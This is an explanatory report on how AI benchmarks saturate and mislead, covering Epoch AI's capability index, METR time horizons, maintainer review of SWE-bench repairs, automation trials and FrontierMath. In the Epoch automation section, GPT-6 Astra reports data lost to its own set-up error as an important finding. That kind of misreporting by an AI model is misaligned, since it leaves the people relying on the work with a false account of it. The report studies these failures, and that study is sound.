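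OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* shows how quickly a test can approach saturation. The company had expanded its hardest "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text, and added more difficult ones. GPT-5.5 still scored 88.1%, up from 83.7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI classified the model's computer-security ability as High under its policy for dangerous abilities, one level below Critical. With less than 12 points left, this test would do little to show whether a later model had reached Critical.

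Developers can respond by testing longer and more realistic attacks, asking outside experts to probe the model, or assuming it has the ability and adding safeguards. OpenAI says it used outside testers and added targeted tests for GPT-5.5. Expert testing takes longer than an automated benchmark and is harder to repeat exactly, which makes small changes between models harder to detect.

Faulty graders can make a model seem safer than it is long before a test is saturated. Suppose a company plans to add safeguards when a model scores 60% on a test of dangerous skills. If the test has as many fatal errors as FrontierMath's first version may have had, its ceiling could be 57%, and a model could solve every sound task without triggering the safeguards. Before setting such a threshold, a developer should have experts complete a sample of the tasks and confirm that the grader accepts their solutions.

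Developers want high scores on tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, but when nearly every model passes, such a test can't show which is safer or whether a new one has become slightly worse. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes its older standard tests for prohibited content as "relatively saturated".

A model with a perfect score can also still fail many times in practice. If it responds safely to all 1,000 of 1,000 independent test prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 3,000 unsafe responses.

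OpenAI's replacement test uses difficult cases where its existing models didn't respond well. The company warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. As with the filter on HLE's questions, some of the original failures were bad luck, so even an equally safe new model would probably fail fewer of these cases. To measure the real improvement, a developer would have to rerun the old models on the same prompts.

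### Repairing and replacing tests

After a benchmark is corrected, new scores can't be compared with earlier ones unless someone reruns or regrades the older models. Epoch AI did both in January 2026. When the grader was wrong, Epoch AI regraded the models' existing answers, so any change in score came entirely from the grader. When a problem's wording was wrong, it had to rerun models, and it reran only those that had scored above 10% on Tier 4.

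Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests, regular updates, published margins of error and a rule for when to retire a benchmark. Larger tests are expensive, since halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, and the added questions need checking too. FrontierMath's makers had trouble keeping even a few hundred problems free of errors. Adding questions without careful checking would narrow the margin of error around a misleading score.

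A harder replacement test gives scores room to rise again, though that room may not last. The replacement needs its own audit, as became clear with SWE-bench Pro soon after OpenAI recommended it. Running the old and new tests on the same models for a time makes it easier to tell whether lower scores on the new test come from harder tasks or stricter graders.

Holding back part of a test helps detect leaks, even if it doesn't prevent saturation. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to all 290 private problems in the first version's Tiers 1 to 3, but to the solutions for only 237. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those 237 and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4 the pattern reversed, and the model solved 25% of the 28 problems that OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 that it didn't. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. With only 53 held-back solutions in the lower tiers, the gap would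 have to be about 15 points to be significant, so a moderate advantage could go undetected.

Another approach is to use problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of such problems, all of which mathematicians have seriously attempted. An editorial board checks that each is interesting enough to include, and a program must be able to verify any proposed solution. These problems have no answer key that could leak or be wrong, and a model that solves one has produced new mathematics.

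Open problems are a poor measure of steady progress, though. Nobody knows in advance how hard they are, and some may have no solution of the required kind. Solving three of them is impressive, but it is weak evidence of how much better a model is than one that solved two. A problem also stops being a good test once it is solved, because later models' training data may contain the solution.

Epoch AI has also built a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already translated 50 of them into Lean, and Epoch AI had an AI system translate the other 18. A person doesn't have to grade each proof, but Lean can't check whether the translation matches the original problem. A small mistranslation could make a hard problem trivial or impossible,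 so someone who understands both the mathematics and the code still has to check the statements.

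## Measuring progress across many benchmarks at once

Scores on a saturated benchmark aren't comparable with scores on the harder one that replaces it. To track AI progress over several years, researchers therefore have to put results from many benchmarks on one scale.

### Why one benchmark cannot show a long trend

A benchmark separates models only when their scores are in the middle of the range. Near 0% or 100%, even a large difference in ability barely changes the score. Data from Epoch AI show this for three mathematics tests. Mock AIME consists of practice papers for the AIME contest, and the FrontierMath scores are from the uncorrected version of Tiers 1 to 3. The second column gives each model's rating on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the joined scale Epoch AI maintains.

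| Model | ECI | GSM8K | Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (July 2023) | 98.4 | 17% | – | – |
| Llama 2 70B (July 2023) | 116.8 | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o3-mini, high effort (January 2025) | 140.5 | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5, high effort (August 2025) | 149.6 | – | 91% | 27% |

Mock AIME scores barely changed between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then rose 70 points in the seven months to o3-mini and 14 points in the next six. On the ECI, the same three steps are about 4, 10 and 9 points, so progress sped up after the first step and then held steady at about 1.4 points a month. Most of the apparent leap and slowdown on Mock AIME came from the shape of the curve relating capability to score on that test.

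### How the index joins overlapping tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method with funding from Google DeepMind. It applies the logistic curve to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

- C is the model's ability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, which is the ability at which a model scores 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope. It is steep when the tasks are about equally hard and shallow when their difficulty varies widely.

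A program estimates all these numbers together. It starts from arbitrary values, predicts every score in the data, and adjusts the values until the total squared error is as small as possible. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The missing scores don't prevent a comparison as long as enough models have taken both easy and hard tests.

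In a simple example of this joining, models A and B take an easy test and a hard one, while model C takes only the hard one.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73.1% | 18.2% | 1 |
| B | 95.3% | 37.8% | 3 |
| C | not taken | 73.1% | 6 |

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the first step is to fix two values. Here the easy test gets a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. (Ho and colleagues did the same with WinoGrande, a test of common sense in language.) The remaining five unknowns follow from the five scores:

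1. On the easy test, a model's ability is now simply the logarithm of its odds of success. That is ln(0.731 ÷ 0.269) = 1 for A and ln(0.953 ÷ 0.047) = 3 for B.
2. On the hard test, the same calculation gives −1.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The log-odds rise by 1 while ability rises by 2, so the hard test's slope is 0.5.
3. B's result on the hard test means that −0.5 = 0.5 × (3 − D), so the test's difficulty is 4.
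4. C's log-odds on the hard test are 1, so 1 = 0.5 × (C − 4), and C's ability is 6.

The formula predicts that C would score 99.8% on the easy test, less than 5 points above B. On the joined scale, C is 3 units ahead of B, a larger gap than the 2 units between B and A.

C's rating depends on A and B, the only models that took both tests. Suppose a better prompt had raised B's score on the easy test by 2 points, to 97.3%. The same steps would put C at about 7.5 instead of 6, although C's own score hadn't changed. Real data contain many more links between tests, so no single score matters this much. They also contain contradictions, so the program minimizes the total error instead of looking for an exact solution.

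### What a rating means

The public index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169. A year earlier, the top rating was 153, for Gemini 3 Pro. The record therefore rose by about 21 points, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Epoch AI's ratings are uncertain by a few points. In the summer of 2026, Claude Fable 5 had a rating of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were all within 1.5 points of it, too close to rank with confidence.

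*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) changed how Epoch AI calculates this uncertainty. A Bayesian model estimates a range of plausible values for all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can also give the probability that one AI model is more capable than another. There is a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The change moved the ratings of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

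Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, which has no maximum. The scale also has no true zero, and Epoch AI chose the numbers 130 and 150 for convenience, so a rating of 174 doesn't mean that a model is 16% more capable than one rated 150. A high rating also doesn't guarantee that a model can do a particular job, as Epoch AI found when it gave models tasks from its own work.

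Ratings can also change after a model's release, because all models' ratings are recalculated together when new results are added. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, while Epoch AI's later figures are 169 and 166. A change of two or three points between ratings published at different times may therefore come only from the recalculation, and the 21-point rise in a year is approximate for the same reason.

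### Whether progress has accelerated

Epoch AI used the index to look for a change in the pace of progress between December 2021 and December 2025. Of the 149 models in the data, 17 set a new record when they came out. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to these records, and then two lines that meet at a break. The break that fit best was in April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before the break and by 15.5 points a year after it.

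To measure the uncertainty, Epoch AI repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data. The 90% interval was 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier pace and 13 to 18 for the later one. The speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the break could have come between March 2023 and August 2024.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared the two fits using a measure that penalizes extra parameters. The two-line fit scored better in 90% of the resamples. This is good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence of a sudden break, because Epoch AI did not test a smooth exponential curve in that analysis.

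It did so in a broader study four months later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon (the length of task a model can complete), an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems. The researchers fitted eight curves to each, where y is the measure and t is time in years:

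| Curve | Formula | Implied progress |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | constant pace |
| Reasoning split | a separate line for each group | one pace for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise linear | one line, or two that meet | at most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | acceleration that depends on p |
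| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | pace that grows by a constant factor |
| Hyperbolic | a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | pace that becomes infinite at a finite date |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so the researchers fitted each curve to the early models only and measured how well it predicted later ones, mainly those released within the next six months. They then added one more model to the early group and repeated the test. For the ECI, the first forecast started from June 2024.

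The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across the three, the trend that performed best treated reasoning models separately, with a one-off jump over other models followed by improvement two to three times as fast. But the researchers already knew when reasoning models had appeared, which gave this split the advantage of hindsight. Several accelerating curves also forecast well on individual measures, so the results don't show whether the pace will hold steady or keep rising.

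Scores on WeirdML V2 did not accelerate, and a single straight line forecast them best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this test and can't use outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have focused on in reinforcement learning. If practice on checkable tasks drove the acceleration on other benchmarks, one would expect roughly this result. Alternatively, the data may be too thin to reveal a change of pace, because they include only about a year of models from before reasoning models.

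A later analysis by Epoch AI estimated that record-setting reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for other models. Claude Fable 5.2 is above that trend. From GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, the record rose by 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 a year. Epoch AI notes that Fable 5.2 is only one data point, and any calculation that ends on a new record tends to make progress look fast.

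In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. That may be optimistic for real data, because they simulated a single clean break, and a real acceleration might be gradual.

### Task length as a measure of progress

METR's time horizon uses a unit that is easier to picture. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each of its tasks, most of which involve software or research. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) is equivalent to:

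chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here, t is the time a person needs, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is h, the value of t at which its chance of success is 50%. A horizon of 4 hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take an expert 4 hours, though the model may finish them much sooner.

A model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length h × (1/4)^(1/β). For a model with a 4-hour horizon, that is 1 hour if β is 1, but only 15 minutes if β is 0.5. Two models with the same horizon can therefore differ greatly in the length of task a user can rely on them to complete.

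Epoch AI's acceleration analysis includes METR's estimates from its original set of tasks:

| Model | Time horizon | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 2.5 to 9.7 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 39 minutes | 18 to 84 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2.3 hours | 1.1 to 4.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20.4 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about every five and a half months. The uncertainty also grew. The top of GPT-5's interval is about 4 times the bottom, while for Claude Opus 4.5 it is 11 times. For the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, which quotes METR's David Rein describing the measurement as "extremely noisy."

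The cause is saturation. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Suppose the longest tasks in a set take 4 hours and β is 1. A model with a 20-hour horizon would complete 83% of those tasks, and one with a 60-hour horizon would complete 94%. On 20 such tasks, the difference is about two successes, which could easily be luck.

METR added longer tasks in January 2026, but its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says the new set still had too few tasks that challenged the latest models. A month later, its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded set as nearly saturated. The current notice in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Longer tasks are costly to make because someone has to establish how long they would take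 an expert, which can be days or weeks.

The ECI can give a rough estimate of newer models' time horizons, but nobody can check it. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. Fable 5.2 scores 24 points above GPT-5, which would imply a horizon of about 64 hours if the relationship still holds far beyond the models used to establish it.

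Horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR (2026) reports that they are fairly similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. It estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A claim that AI can now do tasks of a certain length is therefore true only of particular kinds of task.

METR also found in November 2026 that the pace of progress inside Anthropic had doubled, according to *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026). This doesn't mean that the whole field has sped up as much.

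### Errors that joining does not remove

Combining many benchmarks into one scale reduces the effect of an error in any one of them. If leaked answers inflate a model's score on one benchmark out of twenty, the other nineteen will mostly outweigh it. But if something raises the model's scores on all its tests, the whole gain will appear as ability.

Longer reasoning is a good example. In the data behind the three-test table above, Epoch AI rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with up to 32,000 tokens of it. Its score on Mock AIME rose from 36% to 78%. The 4.4-point gain on the index, from the same model, equals almost four months of progress at 14 points a year. Some of the acceleration since 2024 must come from letting models compute for longer, and the index can't separate that part from better training.

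Elicitation also varies between the scores that go into the index. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself under consistent conditions, but it takes others from outside sources that use different scaffolds for different models. Developers may publish only their favorable results. Epoch AI limits this bias by adding results from its own tests and independent leaderboards, which also report unfavorable ones.

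Training focus is harder to deal with, because one number can't describe a model that is much better at some things than others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI now also publishes separate ratings by subject. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra was rated 170 in mathematics but 164 in software, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167.

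Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimize more heavily for benchmarks than developers of closed models do. If so, the index overstates the open-weight models' capabilities and understates how far they trail the leading closed models.

Agreement between different joined scales is only partly reassuring. The ECI tracks METR's time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with a median of 0.62 for the individual benchmarks that had enough data. It contains more information about general ability than a typical single test. But the three measures that showed acceleration in the April 2026 study all concentrate on mathematics and programming, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning. All three could accelerate even if progress in other fields did not.

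The result also depends on which tests overlap. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it rates a model. A new benchmark on which every model scores near zero provides few useful links, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index from hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, an outside profile of the research group, these overlap too little with the public data for Anthropic's internal ratings to be comparable with the published ones.

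Changing the tests can change a comparison even more when an index is a simple weighted average. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced or upgraded much of its Intelligence Index in October 2026, and the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader went from 3 points to 12. Most of that change probably reflects the harder tests, since a new version of the index doesn't make any model worse. At the same time, the company launched a separate Progress Index to follow models on one continuous scale. If that scale uses different tests from Epoch AI's, it could help show whether an acceleration on the ECI is just a result of the benchmarks Epoch AI chose.

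## Whether higher scores carry over to real work and research

An index that combines many benchmarks still measures only performance on benchmarks. If rising scores reflect general ability, models should also get better at unpublished tasks they weren't trained for, including work that a computer can't grade. People have to judge such work one piece at a time, so studies of it are few and small.

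### Software repairs that pass the tests

METR kept the tasks from SWE-bench Verified but had people grade the answers instead of automated tests. The benchmark requires only that a repair pass those tests, while real projects accept a change only after a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, has read and approved it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed repairs that five models had written for 95 of the 500 tasks. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

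The maintainers read 265 repairs that had passed the tests and 31 that had failed, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Reviewers can be strict and inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 repairs by human programmers that the projects had really accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, and METR used that figure as a baseline:

adjusted score = share of tasks on which maintainers approved the model's repair ÷ 68%

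After the adjustment, a model with approved repairs on 34% of the tasks scores 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 points below the automated test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, about half of the repairs that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

The baseline rests on only 47 human repairs, so its true value could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the gap would be roughly 18 to 30 points, so there is a gap, but its exact size is uncertain.

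Some of the rejected repairs didn't fix the reported problem, or broke other code, despite passing the tests. Others worked but ignored the project's conventions. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of these problems, so part of the 24 points is probably an elicitation gap rather than a limit on the models' abilities.

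METR also found that the adjusted scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. It calls this weak evidence because the difference shrinks to 4 points among record-setting models and reverses on one of the three projects. The gains could be real even if the adjusted scores do rise more slowly. Test scores in this sample rose by about 28 points a year. If maintainers' adjusted approval rate stayed at half of the passing repairs, the adjusted scores would rise by about 14 points a year, and the 14-point gap would be larger than the one METR measured.

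A test score can exaggerate the progress from one release to the next, or miss it. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on nine more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers approved hardly any more of its repairs. Many of its repairs passed tests that the earlier model's had failed, but still fell short on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on only three more tasks than Opus 4, and its main improvement was in code quality. Over the whole period, much of the rise on SWE-bench Verified carried over to code that maintainers would accept, although the scores made the models look about twice as useful as they were.

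The repairs in the March study were small. The human versions changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR comparison. That earlier comparison covered 18 tasks and one model, and its reviewers were METR's own staff. The March study also includes no models from 2026, so its 24-point gap may not apply to models that now score above 90%.

### Epoch AI's own jobs

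Epoch AI went beyond published benchmarks and tested models on work its employees do regularly. The idea came from one researcher, Anson Ho, who tried to hand some tasks to AI agents in February 2026. The agents failed every task, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposes repeating such trials regularly to see how fast AI improves at real jobs.

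Epoch AI has since expanded the trial into a series called the Epoch Automation Reports. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short research articles. The models had to find relevant background and use tools, as an employee would. People graded the results against the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its staff. The score is the percentage of those criteria that the work met, and 100% means that Epoch AI would be content to automate the task.

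Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round with 65% each. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the jobs, because the models may have met the easier criteria. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models, an error that would force a manager to reject the work however good the rest of it was.

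*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two nearly tie on the ECI. But two Claude models reached the lower standard that Epoch AI expects of a contractor, on a task that involved analyzing a data center.

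On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a serious weakness because no automated test can pick the best of several attempts at such work, and a model with this bias can't either.

The finding that no model met the standard on any task partly reflects how Epoch AI chose the tasks. Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI keeps dropping tasks that models have mastered, models will keep failing all the tasks that remain. The filter on HLE's questions had a similar effect.

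The 17-point gap between two models with nearly equal ECI ratings is more informative, because a single bad result couldn't produce it. With 11 tasks, one task can change the average by at most 9 points. If the October and November rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model improved by 17 points within weeks and OpenAI's didn't improve, while both gained on the ECI. A rise across many benchmarks can therefore come with a large improvement at this kind of work or with none, but a few tasks from one research group can't show which is more typical.

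The Remote Labor Index offers a broader check, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best model matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. The newer models also had better scaffolds, so elicitation explains some of the increase. People judged every project, so flawed automated tests can't explain the increase. Models are evidently improving at paid work, from a very low starting point.

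### Problems nobody had solved

Mathematics provides much more impressive evidence. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. On 19 July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, and said it came from work with Claude Fable 5. On 1 August, OpenAI published AI results on ten more problems, which the mathematician Daniel Litt called "a big deal" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*).

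The models can't have memorized these solutions, so the results are strong evidence that higher scores in mathematics partly reflect real ability. The models may still have drawn on published work by combining known methods in new ways. In July 2026, Epoch AI wrote that even the best AI results had so far applied known techniques and not developed new theory. Many good papers by human mathematicians also apply known techniques without developing new theory.

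Announcements can't show how often models succeed, though. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures. Companies also often leave out how many attempts they made, what the attempts cost and how much mathematicians helped.

Their benchmark uses a fixed set of 68 problems, so a success rate can be calculated. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 that were still open in August 2026. He had to judge that a human solution to each would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must write a proof or disproof that the Lean proof checker accepts. It has no internet access, only an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

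GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%. Two of OpenAI's earlier models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none, and neither did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or 5.1. A difference of two problems could easily be luck, but Epoch AI also made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets or different scaffolds. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists every problem it solved:

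| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74: coloring networks that are almost two-colorable | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126: prime factors of sums of pairs | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548: trees inside well-connected networks | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
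| 571: how many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all ten attempts at problems 74 and 126, and every solution cost less than $300. The other four models had all failed both problems. That makes a real difference in ability much more likely than luck. Epoch AI also made 172 extra attempts at 56 of the problems outside these five, and none succeeded.

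Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. In the set {1, 2, 4, 8}, every choice of numbers has a different sum, and the largest number is half of 2⁴. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of n numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that no fixed fraction works. It first did so during the benchmark run, but the solution cost $405, which was over the budget limit, so it didn't count and the score was 3% instead of 4%. Epoch AI had enforced the budget using a cheaper model's prices because OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's.

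The Lean requirement probably makes the scores too low. OpenAI's proof about unit distances was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had written in Lean. A model could find a good argument but run out of money before it finishes translating it into Lean.

FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI's collection of unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check, avoids that burden. It began as a pilot in January 2026 and has 50 problems, each of which requires finding a specific object, such as a graph or a polynomial. Epoch AI runs each model four times per problem, with web search and up to a million tokens of output, and adds a solution to its main chart only after a mathematician has confirmed it. Mathematicians also sort the problems by importance, so that minor results and breakthroughs aren't counted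 as equal.

The first AI solution came in March 2026. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019 and tried several times to prove. Brian had rated the conjecture "Moderately Interesting" and planned to publish the AI's solution. In July, David Turturean solved a problem from the "Solid Result" category, working mainly with GPT-5.6 Pro.

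Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of these problems have no solution of the required kind, so the highest possible score could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. An Erdős problem in Lean is less likely to be unsolvable, because a model can also succeed by proving the conjecture false. Epoch AI also removed two problems from its set in July because their checking programs might have missed correct solutions.

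Human experts have also judged AI solutions favorably. The First Proof project uses problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but never published. In its second round, thirty referees reviewed the solutions of four AI systems without knowing who had written them, and gave a passing grade to at least one solution for 7 of the 10 problems. The referees also considered novelty and clarity, which Lean can't check.

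Mathematicians are also using AI in their research. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Authors may have become more willing to mention AI, but that is unlikely to account for all of such a large rise in four months.

### How both findings can be true

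GPT-6 Astra settled an Erdős problem from 1931 and, within about two months, botched a small pilot experiment. The Erdős problem was harder by human standards, but its statement contained all the information needed to solve it, and Lean could confirm when the model had succeeded. In the pilot experiment, the model had to identify the missing answers as a mistake in the set-up without being told.

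Most benchmarks, like the Erdős problem and the tasks that suit reinforcement learning, are fully specified and easy to check. Higher scores should therefore carry over best to work of the same kind. Hong and colleagues found this pattern at Epoch AI, where the models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment or learning a style from examples.

Failures also do less harm in research that can be checked automatically than in an ordinary job. The benchmark run with GPT-6 Astra cost roughly $20,000 and solved two problems. About $10,000 per solution is a modest price for an important theorem, and the 66 failures did no harm because Lean rejected them automatically. An employee who succeeded on 2 tasks out of 68 would be worse than useless, since someone else would have to check everything to find the two. A model can therefore transform parts of research while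 it is still too unreliable to do an ordinary job alone.

Research includes work that neither mathematics benchmark measures. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test gives models good questions, while mathematicians often find it harder to decide what to ask than to find the answer. The solved problems are evidence of a real gain in solving stated problems, but they don't show how much models have improved at choosing which problems to work on.

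Reliability also affects when higher scores start to matter economically. While a person still has to check and correct a model's work, raising the share of criteria it meets from 65% to 82% may save only a little time. Once the work is reliably good enough, the person can stop doing the task, as Epoch AI's staff have begun to do with basic charts. Steady progress in ability could therefore cause sudden changes at work, for much the same reason that it causes sudden jumps on all-or-nothing tests.

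## How to interpret a one-year rise: FrontierMath from 2024 to 2026

The possible causes of a higher score predict different results when someone reruns old models, trains them further or changes the test.

| Cause | What it predicts | What else could give the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | An old model scores higher when testers rerun it with new settings | Chance differences between runs |
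| Training on similar tasks | Older models catch up after the same fine-tuning | Fine-tuning that teaches new skills |
| Contamination | Scores drop on fresh questions of the same kind | Fresh questions that are harder |
| Faulty questions | Old models' scores change when the makers correct the test | New settings adopted at the same time |
| Greater general ability | Newer models also do better on unrelated, newly written tests | Training aimed at several fields at once |

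Several causes can act at once, so evidence for one isn't evidence against the others. The shape of the scoring curve isn't in the table because it affects how large any gain looks in points, whatever caused the gain.

FrontierMath is a good benchmark to try this on because its top score rose from about 2% to more than 90% in under two years, and Epoch AI has published detailed records of how it ran the test and what went wrong.

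### The problems and who can see them

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 after working with more than 60 mathematicians. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, describes its history. Tier 1 problems are about as hard as difficult undergraduate or olympiad questions, Tier 2 problems suit graduate students, and Tier 3 problems resemble the exploratory research of an early doctoral student. The completed set of 300 problems was 20% Tier 1, 40% Tier 2 and 40% Tier 3. Epoch AI added Tier 4 in the summer of 2025. Its contributors, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, each spent several weeks on a small research project and turned the result into a problem with a checkable answer.

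The problems require an answer but no proof. A model writes a short Python function that returns a number or formula, and a program checks the result. This makes grading easy, but some problems have shortcuts. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved one Tier 4 problem by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

To compare humans with AI models, Epoch AI held a competition at MIT, where eight teams of strong students and experts had 4.5 hours and internet access to solve 23 problems. The average team solved 19%. Together, the teams solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team got right. After adjusting for the full benchmark's mix of difficulty, Epoch AI put the human baseline at roughly 30% to 50%. That range is shaky, because the same adjustment would give OpenAI's o4-mini a score of about 37%, but it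 scored 19%.

OpenAI commissioned the original 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that many of the contributing mathematicians didn't know this. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI agreed verbally not to train on them. As a further check, Epoch AI withheld some of the solutions and some of the Tier 4 problems from OpenAI.

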